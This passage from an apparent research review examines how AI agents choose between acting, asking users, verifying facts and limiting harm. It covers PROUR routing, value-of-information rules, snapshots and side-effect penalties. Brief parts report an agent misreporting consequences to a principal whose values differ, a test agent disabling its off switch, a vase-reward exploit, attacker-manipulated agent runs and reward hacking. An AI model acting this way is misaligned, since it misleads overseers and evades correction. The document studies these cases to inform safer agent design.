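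Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and receive the contents or leave it shut and receive 0. If she decides alone, she opens it and receives 2 on average. Bob can find out one value that isn't in the box. If she lets him decide and he shares her values, he opens it unless he has ruled out the 8, and her average rises to 7/3. But suppose opening the box is worth either 4 more to Bob than to Alice or 3 less, with equal probability. In the first case he always opens it. In the second he opens it only after ruling out the −5. Across both cases, her average is 23/12, which is less than 2, so she should decide herself.

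With these numbers, Alice can calculate how sure she needs to be that Bob shares her values. If s is the probability that he does, delegating is worth 7/3 × s + 23/12 × (1 − s), which is above 2 when s is above 20%. Now suppose she is certain that he shares her values, but his information may be worthless without his knowing it. If it is, the value he thinks he has ruled out is random, so he would refuse a third of the time without good reason, and her average would be 4/3. She should therefore delegate only if she is more than two-thirds sure that his information is sound. In this example, bad information lowers her average more than different values do, but larger differences in values would reverse that.

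Herrmann and colleagues also consider what they call reach, meaning that the agent may have options the principal lacks. If Bob could also open boxes that contain only gains, Alice might do well to delegate to him even if their values differed somewhat. If he could open boxes with much larger losses, delegating might be a mistake even if he was well informed. The decision to delegate therefore depends on an agent's permissions as well as its judgement.

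Alice might try to avoid the problem by asking Bob what he has ruled out and deciding herself. If he answers honestly, she gets the full 7/3 whatever his values are. But if opening the box is worth 4 more to him than to her, he wants it open even when he has ruled out the 8. He knows she would leave it shut if he told her so, which gives him a reason to say he ruled out something else. A principal who doubts an agent's values therefore has some reason to doubt what it tells her about consequences.

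## The view that each question should go to the source that can answer it

Even an honest principal can't answer every question, and no database records everything she wants. Developers of language-model agents therefore tend to ask where an agent could find the fact it lacks. A check in the wrong place doesn't help, as when the storage agent did a dry run but didn't know whether its principal valued the files. In 2026, several research groups built or tested agents that choose between acting, clarifying and verifying. In most of their experiments, another language model plays the principal, called the "user".

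### Where the missing facts are

Li and colleagues call this choice "uncertainty routing" and studied it in tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to customers, looks up records and changes orders or flight bookings. In one example, a customer wants to move to a later flight. An agent that can only ask questions finds out what "later" means, but then asks the customer for a ticket number that is already in the records. An agent that can only check records finds the reservation and the available flights, then books the wrong flight because it never found out what "later" meant.

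To see how often an agent's missing information has to come from the user, the researchers had a language model label 19,022 steps from past runs and corrected the labels by hand. In 89.1% of these steps, the agent could get what it needed from records, company policy, a calculation or the earlier conversation. In the other 10.9%, only the user could supply it, for example by choosing between return flights. In 645 steps, the agent asked the user for something it could have looked up.

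These proportions reflect the kind of work. A customer-service agent can consult a database, whereas an agent planning a wedding would need to ask its principal far more often. The proportions also depend on a debatable rule by which Li and colleagues count identifiers, such as a customer or reservation number, as facts about the world because a profile lookup can supply them. Identifiers were the largest group, with 6,438 steps. Sometimes an agent has to ask the customer for an identifier first, and if that were true of every step in the group, the user's share would rise to about 45%.

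### Splitting the agent's uncertainty

The PROUR system decides where to look by comparing what the agent would do under different readings of the request. At each step, a language model makes five separate guesses at the user's goal from the conversation so far and proposes four possible next actions for each guess. The system pools the valid proposals, removes duplicates, and calculates the probability the model assigns to each action under each guess. This gives a probability distribution pₖ for each guess k, and p̄ is the average of the five distributions.

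Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) × ln p(a)

It is zero when one action is certain, and highest when all the actions are equally likely. PROUR splits the entropy of the average distribution into two parts:

H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)] + average of H(pₖ)

The part in brackets measures how much the guesses differ on what to do. The last term measures how unsure the agent would still be if it knew the user's goal.

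Suppose an agent has two equally likely guesses at what "later" means, that evening or the next day. If the agent knows everything else, each guess dictates a different booking. Now suppose that the meaning of "later" makes no difference to the next step, but the agent doesn't know whether the airline allows changes to this ticket. Under either guess, it is equally inclined to change the booking or to cancel it and buy another. Its average distribution is 50–50 in both situations, so the total entropy is the same, ln 2 or about 0.69:

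| Situation | Total entropy | Disagreement between guesses | Entropy within guesses | What PROUR does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each guess dictates a different action | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | Asks the user |
| Both guesses leave the same two actions at 50–50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | Checks the world |

An agent with a single measure of uncertainty couldn't distinguish these situations.

If the disagreement is above 0.25, PROUR asks the user. Otherwise, it checks the world if the entropy within guesses is above 0.20 and acts if the entropy is lower. It considers asking the user first because which fact is worth checking may depend on what the user wants. Li and colleagues chose the two thresholds to fit 240 labelled steps. Under their labelling instructions, a missing email address calls for checking the world, even if only the customer knows the address.

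A second, smaller model then writes the question. Li and colleagues trained it with a reward equal to how much seeing the answer raised the log-probability it gave to the correct target. The target was the user's true goal when the model asked the user a question, and the correct next action when it requested a check. The simulated user gave details only in reply to precise questions, so the model couldn't earn a reward by asking "Anything else?" Another model carried out the checks. It could read data but not change it, and it had to cite evidence or report that it had too little.

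Li and colleagues call the disagreement "aleatoric" and the remaining entropy "epistemic". This reverses the usual labels, which *Position* gives for the same equation. In the usual version, the guesses are possible models of the data, and more data would remove the disagreement between them. In Li and colleagues' version, the guesses are about a user's goal. The arithmetic is the same, but anyone who read their results with the usual labels in mind would send every question to the wrong source.

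The method can fail in two ways. If all five guesses share the same misreading, they won't disagree, so the agent won't ask. Entropy within a guess can also be high simply because two actions are equally good, in which case the agent has nothing to check.

### How well routing worked

Li and colleagues tested PROUR on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, running each task three times. The model that wrote the questions had been trained only on retail tasks.

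| Method | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.9 |
| Clarifying only | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.2 |
| Verifying only | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.7 |
| Routing by a plain prompt | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.3 |

Routing gave the best average and took the fewest steps. But verifying alone beat routing on airline tasks by one success in 150 attempts, and did slightly worse than the base agent on retail tasks. Clarifying alone had a better average than verifying alone, although about nine in ten gaps were about the world. So how often a kind of gap occurs is a poor guide to how much an agent gains by filling it.

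The routing rule accounts for only part of the improvement, and it doesn't help much if the agent asks bad questions. A plain prompt that told a model to choose between acting, clarifying and verifying came within 2.4 points of PROUR. When Li and colleagues kept the rule but replaced the trained question-writer with an untrained copy of the same model, average success fell to 22.51%, lower than the trained question-writer achieved with clarifying alone.

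On tau³-bench, a later version of the test that adds telecom tasks, PROUR again had the best average (29.00%, against 26.33% for the plain prompt), but the plain prompt did better on the airline tasks (36% against 30%).

Even with PROUR, the default agent, a small model called Qwen3-8B, failed more than 70% of the tasks. The method continued to help as agents improved. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the three agents compared, average success rose from 37.12% to 48.20%. PROUR takes a lot of computation, since estimating the two kinds of uncertainty requires 30 model calls at each step. More estimates don't always improve results. When Li and colleagues limited PROUR to 16 estimates per task, average success was 29.42%, slightly higher than with no limit.

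The thresholds don't transfer well between models either. An agent built on GLM-4-32B succeeded 33.26% of the time with thresholds set for Qwen3-8B and 37.00% with its own. An entropy of 0.25 evidently means different things in different models, so a developer who changes the model has to set the thresholds again.

### Asking the model how clear the request is

A method that needs less computation is to have the agent report the two kinds of uncertainty itself. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Gregory Matsnev has a model give two scores between 0 and 1 at each step. "Request uncertainty" is 0 if the user has specified everything that matters and 1 if critical details are missing. "Action confidence" is the model's confidence that its next action will help. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. This takes one model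 call per step and works with commercial models whose internal probabilities developers can't see.

A single confidence score can't show which source an agent should consult. An agent looking for "a shirt" may report low confidence because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts or because the user didn't mention a size, and it should ask the user only in the second case.

Matsnev tested the method with five models on a simulated web shop and a text-based household simulator. He removed details from half the tasks, so that "put a clean mug on the desk" might not mention the mug or the desk. He scored the agents by F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's requests for clarification that were needed) with recall (the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked). Averaged over the models, the two-score method achieved an F1 of about 0.68 in the household tasks. A single confidence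 score achieved 0.39, or 0.50 if the agent could also see its earlier scores. In the shop, the figures were about 0.46, 0.18 and 0.21, in the same order.

These gains are large, but the starting point was very low. Since half the tasks were incomplete, an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The two-score method's F1 was barely higher than that in the household tasks and well below it in the shop, where its decisions to ask or not were right about 49% of the time on average.

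Using two scores instead of one also lowered task success, from 28.6% to 27.0% averaged over all the models and tests. Matsnev found that agents using two scores sometimes devoted most of their reasoning to whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the action. All the methods he tested also produced overconfident agents. He concludes that developers should train models to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty rather than prompt them to.

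### Uncertainty that can stay unresolved

An agent can notice that it doesn't know a preference and still have no reason to ask about it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, who are a different group from the developers of PROUR, propose a test for this. For each preference p that the user might have, let Γ(p) be the set of actions that would be acceptable. The agent then looks for actions that belong to all of these sets:

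R = the intersection of Γ(p) over every possible p

If R contains any actions, the agent should take one of them. If R is empty but every preference has acceptable actions, the agent should ask the user about their preferences. If no action meets the user's fixed requirements, as when no apartment fits both the budget and the commute, learning more about the user's tastes won't help. The agent should instead "relax" the request by proposing the smallest permitted change that makes it possible to meet.

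This test and PROUR's can give different results. Suppose a user wants either the cheapest flight or the earliest one, and the agent doesn't know which. Flights A and B tie for cheapest, and B and C tie for earliest. The agent can book B without asking. But if it splits its probability evenly between the two acceptable flights under each guess about what the user wants, the disagreement between the guesses is about 0.35, and PROUR would have it ask.

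*Ask, Relax, or Act?* reports results on 4,320 puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching partners. The puzzles come in pairs with the same kind of uncertainty, but the model should act in one and intervene in the other. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 92.57% of the puzzles and got both puzzles right in 85.56% of the pairs. Both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 were good at recognising when they needed to intervene, and most of their errors came on puzzles where they should simply have acted. These puzzles accounted for 303 of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551.

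More detailed instructions improved these decisions. On half the puzzles, the researchers also tried a prompt that specified what an answer must contain and asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. With this prompt, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.59% to 97.59%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 85.74% to 94.21%. Some unnecessary questions may therefore come from models that detect missing information without checking whether it would change anything.

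The puzzles list every preference the user might have, which real requests don't. The test also ignores probabilities, so an agent that followed it strictly would interrupt a user to rule out a preference that one person in a thousand has, even if a wrong guess would hardly matter.

### What agents do with incomplete instructions

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took long tasks that agents could usually complete and removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions. They sorted the results into three groups: omissions that made every attempt fail, omissions that made the outcome vary, and omissions that didn't matter because the agents worked out what was missing. The final set has 285 tasks with incomplete instructions, drawn from three benchmarks. Agents could question a simulated user who knew the original instructions.

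On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every task in at least one of three attempts when it had full instructions. It completed 47% of tasks with incomplete instructions, and 78% when it could also ask questions. None of the five models tested on this benchmark did as well by asking questions as it did with full instructions.

The models differed greatly in how much they asked. With questions allowed, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed an extra 32% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts, averaging 1.73 questions when it did, and Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73%, averaging 1.11, so GPT-5.2's additional questions took up the user's time without producing a larger gain. Frequent questions were useful on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software repairs, where GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of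 attempts on that benchmark and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The agents' beliefs about the user also mattered. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124, and the questions improved its score for partial progress by 16.7 points instead of 25.6. The agent had some sense that questions take up the user's time, but it had only a one-sentence description from which to judge how much.

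Vague instructions could be worse than missing ones, because agents noticed a complete omission more easily. When an instruction mentioned "the file", they often assumed they knew which file it meant. The difficulty of noticing a gap may partly explain why some agents in long tasks ask too little while models solving puzzles intervene too much. The puzzles offered asking as one of a few possible answers, but an agent in the middle of a repair has to notice for itself that there is something to ask.

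### Thresholds or stakes

An agent that uses entropy to decide when to ask ignores how much a mistake would matter. If it is split evenly between two actions, its entropy is 0.69 whether it is choosing a font or a drug dose. Suppose the wrong choice would reduce the payoff by L. A reliable answer prevents that loss half the time, so it is worth L/2. If asking reduces the payoff by 1, the agent should ask only when L is above 2.

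Unlikely disasters cause the more serious errors. Suppose an assistant is about to close an online account that its user seems to have abandoned. Closing it is worth 10, but there is a 2% chance that the user still needs the data in it, and then closing it would lose 300. The entropy over what the user wants is only about 0.10, so an agent with PROUR's threshold of 0.25 would close the account, even though asking the user first would prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × 300 = 6. PROUR's five guesses about what the user wants might not even include this possibility. If each guess has a 2% chance of including it, all five will miss it about 90% of the time.

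The alternative is to calculate the value of information directly. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model list what the user might want, with probabilities, and then simulate the possible answers to each question it could ask. The value of a question is the difference between the two sides of Good's inequality, with the user's answer as the evidence. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

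They compared this rule with several others, including one that asks questions until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With a very low penalty per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Across four kinds of task and a range of penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning.

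Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. In simulated household tasks, their agent satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It even did better than an agent that always asked. They also criticise choosing questions by how much uncertainty the answers would remove. Asking why someone is travelling may reveal a lot about them without affecting which flight to book.

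Their method also covers learning from mistakes. If a user can easily correct the agent, acting may be the easiest way to find out what they want. Suppose the agent's first guess is right 70% of the time, and a correction takes the user as much effort as answering a question. The user makes that effort every time if the agent asks first, but only 30% of the time if it acts first. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct answers afterwards, their agent calculated that asking often had no advantage. This reasoning applies only when a mistake is easy to undo, and irreversible actions need other safeguards.

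The same reasoning applies to tools. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that can seek support from a person, a database or a program. They want it to seek support as rarely as possible while limiting the share of cases in which it works alone when support would have helped. They prove that the best policy is to seek support when the probability that it would materially improve the result is above a threshold. The agent can't calculate this probability from its own uncertainty alone, because an uncertain agent gains nothing from a source that doesn't have the answer. Since the agent finds out whether support would have helped only by seeking it, their method sometimes seeks support at random. The basic rule treats slight and vital improvements the same, but Kiyani and colleagues note that a designer could measure the size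 of the improvement instead.

People also take the stakes into account, though not very precisely. In an experiment in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined carrying out requests such as fetching a pot from a kitchen cabinet, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask a clarifying question. Ratings were about 20 points higher when the request had two possible readings than when it had one. A third reading made no further difference. Raising the stakes, from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added about 4.5 points.

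An agent that could calculate the value of every question and every check could follow the Bayesian advice and skip the routing step. But the calculation needs utilities. Dong and colleagues supplied theirs, such as the 1 and the 10, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model estimate how well each outcome would suit the user. An agent that doesn't know what its principal wants may not know how bad a mistake would be either. Routing by disagreement avoids this problem because it doesn't use utilities, but without them it can't distinguish a low-stakes question, such as which font to use, from a high-stakes one, such as what dose of a drug to give.

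### Uncertainty that changes during a conversation

*Position*, by Michael Kirchhof, Gjergji Kasneci and Enkelejda Kasneci, questions whether fixed categories of uncertainty make sense for an agent that can talk. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out. The release date depends on the country, which the user hasn't mentioned. The chatbot can't work out the answer from the conversation so far, so the uncertainty looks irreducible. But it can ask which country the user means, so the uncertainty is also reducible. Following earlier work in engineering, Kirchhof and his co-authors describe the uncertainty as reducible until the agent decides to stop asking questions, and irreducible from then on, unless it thinks of another question.

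They propose a separate category, underspecification, for uncertainty that arises because the user hasn't said enough. The agent may not know what task the user has in mind, or it may know the task but lack some detail of the context. Users can usually explain the task, but they may not know the missing detail.

They also doubt that the two parts of the entropy equation measure different things in practice. They cite a study of image classifiers that compared many ways of splitting uncertainty and found the two parts strongly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. On 240 labelled airline steps, however, PROUR's choices among acting, asking and checking had an average F1 score of 74% across the three options, compared with 54% for a plain prompt. The two parts must therefore have carried some separate information, at least as the labellers had defined the categories.

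The criticism weakens the case for the labels more than the case for routing. Routing depends on where an answer can be found, as with Young's hidden coin. An agent can't settle that for good at the start of a task, because a user who doesn't know a detail today may learn it tomorrow, and a database may turn out to be out of date.

Timing also matters because an answer about the goal is less useful to an agent once it has finished the work that the answer would have changed. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask questions during long tasks, cites earlier research in which people's results depended on when they were interrupted.

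### Questions the user cannot answer

Users often know facts about the world as well as their own wishes, so asking them can resolve more than value uncertainty. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests planning agents on tasks where an operator's notes for the day contain facts missing from the records. A program calculates how much worse the plan could be if each fact stayed unknown, and some facts are included as controls because they would not change the plan. Pu and colleagues found that questions helped both when the instructions left out a data source and when they left out part of the goal.

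But users can't answer every question. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied agents that fix software from incomplete bug reports. Removing information from the reports cut the agents' success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. A good question had to be about something that would help with the repair and that the person reporting the bug could be expected to know. That person can say what URL appears in an error message, but probably can't describe the internal state of the cache manager.

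Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions that met both conditions. Agents that used its questions fixed as many bugs as agents that used GPT-5's, and it asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. A language model again stood in for the users and answered from the full report. Real people may know less or more than the report contains.

A user may also answer wrongly, or without having thought about the matter before. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, gives a rule for unreliable answers. Let e be the agent's chance of a mistake if it decides alone, ε the chance that the user's answer is wrong, and κ the cost of asking, measured in the same units as a mistake. If the agent will follow whatever answer it gets, it should ask only when

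e > κ + ε

If the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong and asking the user is as bad as a 5% chance of a mistake, it's worth doing only if the user's answer is wrong less than 15% of the time. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar pension plans could easily be wrong more often than that. If they have no preference yet, their answer can't be right or wrong in this sense, so the agent has no value of ε to put into the rule.

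## The view that harm should be limited when neither uncertainty can be removed

A principal with no settled preference can't tell an agent what she wants, and some scripts can't be tested before they run for real. In either case, the agent can still limit the damage a mistake would do. Some researchers recommend doing this before working out whether the agent is uncertain about values or consequences, because one precaution can sometimes cover both.

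### A snapshot before the deletion

Suppose the storage agent copies the folder and the backups to another machine before it runs the script, and that this snapshot reduces the payoff by 1. If the deletion turns out badly, the agent restores the copy and the principal ends up with 0 instead of −30. In both case V and case C, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7

The snapshot matches the right check in each case, and the agent doesn't have to know which check is right. If the agent has both doubts, the snapshot is worth 0.64 × 10 − 1 = 5.4, which is more than the 4.6 from asking first and then making a dry run.

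These figures assume that someone notices the loss while the copy still exists. If this happens with probability q, the snapshot is worth 1 + 6q, so it is better than deleting immediately only when q is above 1/6. The principal may not look for treasured photographs for years, and people may not notice that backups are missing until they need one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In the reports that record whether users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% stayed unaware. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people don't report losses they haven't noticed. In 40% of the reports with a known outcome, users could not fully recover, and in another 29% recovery took substantial effort.

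The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can go back to an earlier snapshot. The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also did hidden damage. In eight, the agent undid the damage without prompting, as when a formatting tool deleted documentation. In the other three, the agent accepted damage that looked like something the user might want. One deployment script copied the source code to a new place and deleted the original folder. The agent could see what the commands did in all 11 tasks, so its three errors were about what the user wanted. Because the changes were still in the staging area, the user could reject them.

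On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS's protection reduced how often Claude Code needed the user's attention from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task. Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it.

### What a snapshot cannot restore

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person can delete its own copy of the message, but the recipient may already have read it.

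Restoring a snapshot can also do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file erased changes that someone else had made since it was saved. A program that merged the versions kept everyone's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but it could not resolve overlapping edits. An agent therefore needs to check what has happened since it took a snapshot before restoring it.

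Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, R0 to R4, by how well someone could reverse their effects. Of the 203 tools above R0, they placed 115 in R4, which includes anything that deliberately sends content to outsiders. These labels are a draft. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and were more cautious for 67. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count every notification an action might trigger.

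Asking for approval only before steps that are hard to reverse may not save the principal many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of 1,209 harmless runs and found that such a rule would have produced 1,904 requests for approval, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data. In 29 other runs, where an attacker had manipulated the agent, the reversibility rule would have paused the harmful action for approval every time, and the simpler rule would have done so in 18. The reversibility rule would have caught the other 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

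Physical actions are often harder to reverse than digital ones. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility among five constraints that an agent meets when it moves from operating a computer to operating a robot. Of the 64 benchmarks for such agents that the paper examines, only five explicitly test whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions, and three explicitly test whether it can verify the result. So there is little evidence about how reliably agents would notice their own mistakes in time.

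### Worst cases and regrets

When it can't reverse a mistake, an agent can look for an action that would turn out tolerably whatever the truth is. Robust planning does this for doubts about consequences. The agent starts with a set of transition models that it considers possible and chooses the policy π that does best in the worst of them:

max over π of [min over P of V(π, P)]

where V(π, P) is the value of policy π if P is the true transition model.

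For doubts about values, planners often use minimax regret. The regret of a policy under a reward function r is the difference between the best result available under r and the result of that policy:

regret(π, r) = [max over π′ of V(π′, r)] − V(π, r)

The agent chooses the policy whose largest regret, over all the reward functions it considers possible, is smallest.

An agent can apply either rule to either kind of doubt, and in the storage example they give different advice:

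| What the agent does | If deletion is harmless | If deletion is harmful | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Deletes at once | 10 | −30 | −30 | 30 |
| Takes a snapshot, then deletes | 9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A worst-case planner does nothing, because even the snapshot could leave the principal worse off by 1. An agent that minimises its largest regret takes the snapshot. Neither rule uses the 20% figure, so neither choice would change if the chance of a bad loss were one in a million. Percentile methods avoid this by setting aside the least likely models.

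Regret is a suitable measure when values are uncertain because possible reward functions can differ in their general level. Suppose one of two possible principals would be 100 units less happy than the other whatever the agent did. A worst-case planner would plan only for the less happy one. The 100 units don't affect regret, because they lower the result of the agent's choice and the best available result equally.

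Planning for the worst case also requires different assumptions for the two kinds of uncertainty. If the transitions are known, Grand-Clément shows that an agent can find a worst-case plan over rewards when the set of possible reward functions is closed, bounded and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). When the transitions are uncertain, the standard methods also need the set of possible transitions to be "rectangular", meaning that the transition probabilities in one state do not restrict which ones are possible in another. An agent that knows that at most one of its two scripts is faulty would then have to plan as though both might be. When rewards and transitions are both uncertain, and a reward can depend on the next state, even computing the worst case for a single fixed policy is NP-hard in general.

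### Penalties for side effects

Worst-case planning and minimax regret both need a list of possibilities, which may leave out the true one. Another approach is to treat the designer's reward function as probably wrong and discourage the agent from changing much beyond what its task requires. Relative reachability, for example, penalises an agent for actions that leave it less able to reach other states of the world than it would otherwise have been.

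Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this into attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent its main reward function R and several auxiliary ones, which stand for other things it might later have to do. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and then pursued i as well as possible. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, then

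penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose that the storage agent gets a reward of 10 for deleting the folder and that λ is 12. If the only auxiliary goal is to read old files, and deletion cuts what the agent can attain from 8 to 0, the penalty divided by the scale is 1. Deleting is worth 10 − 12 × 1 = −2, so the agent keeps the folder. If the only auxiliary goal is instead to store new files, and deletion raises what the agent can attain from 8 to 10, the penalty divided by the scale is 0.25. Deleting is worth 10 − 12 × 0.25 = 7, so the agent deletes the folder. By choosing the auxiliary goals, the designer has partly decided how much old files matter. If the goal is to read old files, a snapshot would greatly reduce the penalty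 because the agent could still recover them.

Turner and colleagues found that the designer's choice may matter less than this example suggests. They generated the auxiliary functions at random and tested whether agents in five small grid worlds could finish their task, or wait, without causing a particular side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. An agent that used the full method and could plan ahead passed all five tests. In one world, as few as five random auxiliary functions were enough. Turner and colleagues explain that random functions can work because many goals depend on the same things. For example, a robot that breaks a factory's equipment makes it harder to produce any of the goods that equipment can make.

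In one test, agents could disable their off switch. The agent that used relative reachability did so, because staying on didn't reduce the states it could reach. The agent that used attainable utility preservation left the switch alone, because that method counts gains as well as losses, and avoiding shutdown greatly increases what an agent can attain. Unlike in Russell's theory, this agent's reason to accept shutdown doesn't depend on uncertainty about what people want.

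Drawing goals evenly at random still relies on an assumption about values, namely that every state is equally likely to matter. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) observes that people often value some states much more than others and suggests giving each state a weight, but someone would then have to supply the weights.

The baseline, with which the agent compares the effects of its action, involves assumptions of its own:

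- The starting state. Using this assumes that the world was already well arranged when the agent began. In one test, the agent blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone, because the pallet's movement was a change.
- The state that would exist if the agent had never acted. This assumes that events were going well without it. An agent with a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have done without the agent.
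- The state that would follow if the agent did nothing now. Turner and colleagues prefer this baseline, which assumes that people and natural processes keep adjusting to what the agent has done.

The penalty mainly guards against the designer's uncertainty about values. Turner and colleagues describe λ as, loosely, the designer's belief about how wrong R might be. But an agent can't calculate what it will be able to attain unless it can predict the effects of its actions. The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its grid world, while a version that learned without a model disabled the off switch. Overman and Bayati (2026) add in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

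### Pessimism and mentors

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent meant to avoid harms that nobody has thought to specify. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world models, which predict its observations and rewards. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

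In case C, β works like the confidence level in Delage and Mannor's method. The storage agent deletes the folder if β is 0.75 and leaves it alone if β is 0.95.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor according to its beliefs, and uses them to estimate what the mentor would achieve. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead.

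Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't need to know how to define the event.

These results assume that the true environment is among the agent's world models and that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor. The safety result also requires a set of world models suited to the class of events. Designers can make this set so broad that the assumption about the environment is harmless, but then no computer could do the calculations exactly. The guarantee applies to beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones, and it no longer covers a harmful event once it has happened.

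Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who acts can protect against dangers the mentor wouldn't recognise. For example, a system administrator who always runs clear-outs at noon may never have considered what would happen if one ran during the nightly backup. Letting the administrator run the clear-out avoids that danger, but the same administrator might approve the agent's plan to run one at midnight, during the backup.

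*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result without an explicit worst case. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trying every kind of behaviour, which is unacceptable if some mistakes are permanent. The agent in this paper asks a mentor for help and applies what it learns to similar states. The reward it loses while learning and the number of times it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so their averages per step fall towards zero. If the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million.

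The main assumption is that knowledge transfers between states that look similar to the agent. A folder that resembles a hundred discarded ones but contains the only copy of a contract would violate it. Agents without a mentor need other strong assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes earlier algorithms that learned to respect unknown safety constraints without help, but needed a safe policy at the start, periodic resets, and a signal showing how harmful each unsafe action was.

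A mentor's actions reflect both what the mentor wants and what the mentor expects to happen, so a mentor can compensate for an agent's ignorance about values or consequences. This works only if one person is reliable about both, and the storage agent's principal may not be.

### Tests of caution based on uncertainty

These guarantees are for idealised agents. In 2026, several researchers proposed simpler rules that make an agent more cautious as its measured uncertainty rises. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

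μ / (1 + λ × (w₁ × σₘ + w₂ × σₕ))

where μ is the estimated value of the action, σₘ is the disagreement among several estimates that the agent has learned, and σₕ is the disagreement among human raters about the reward. λ, w₁ and w₂ are settings.

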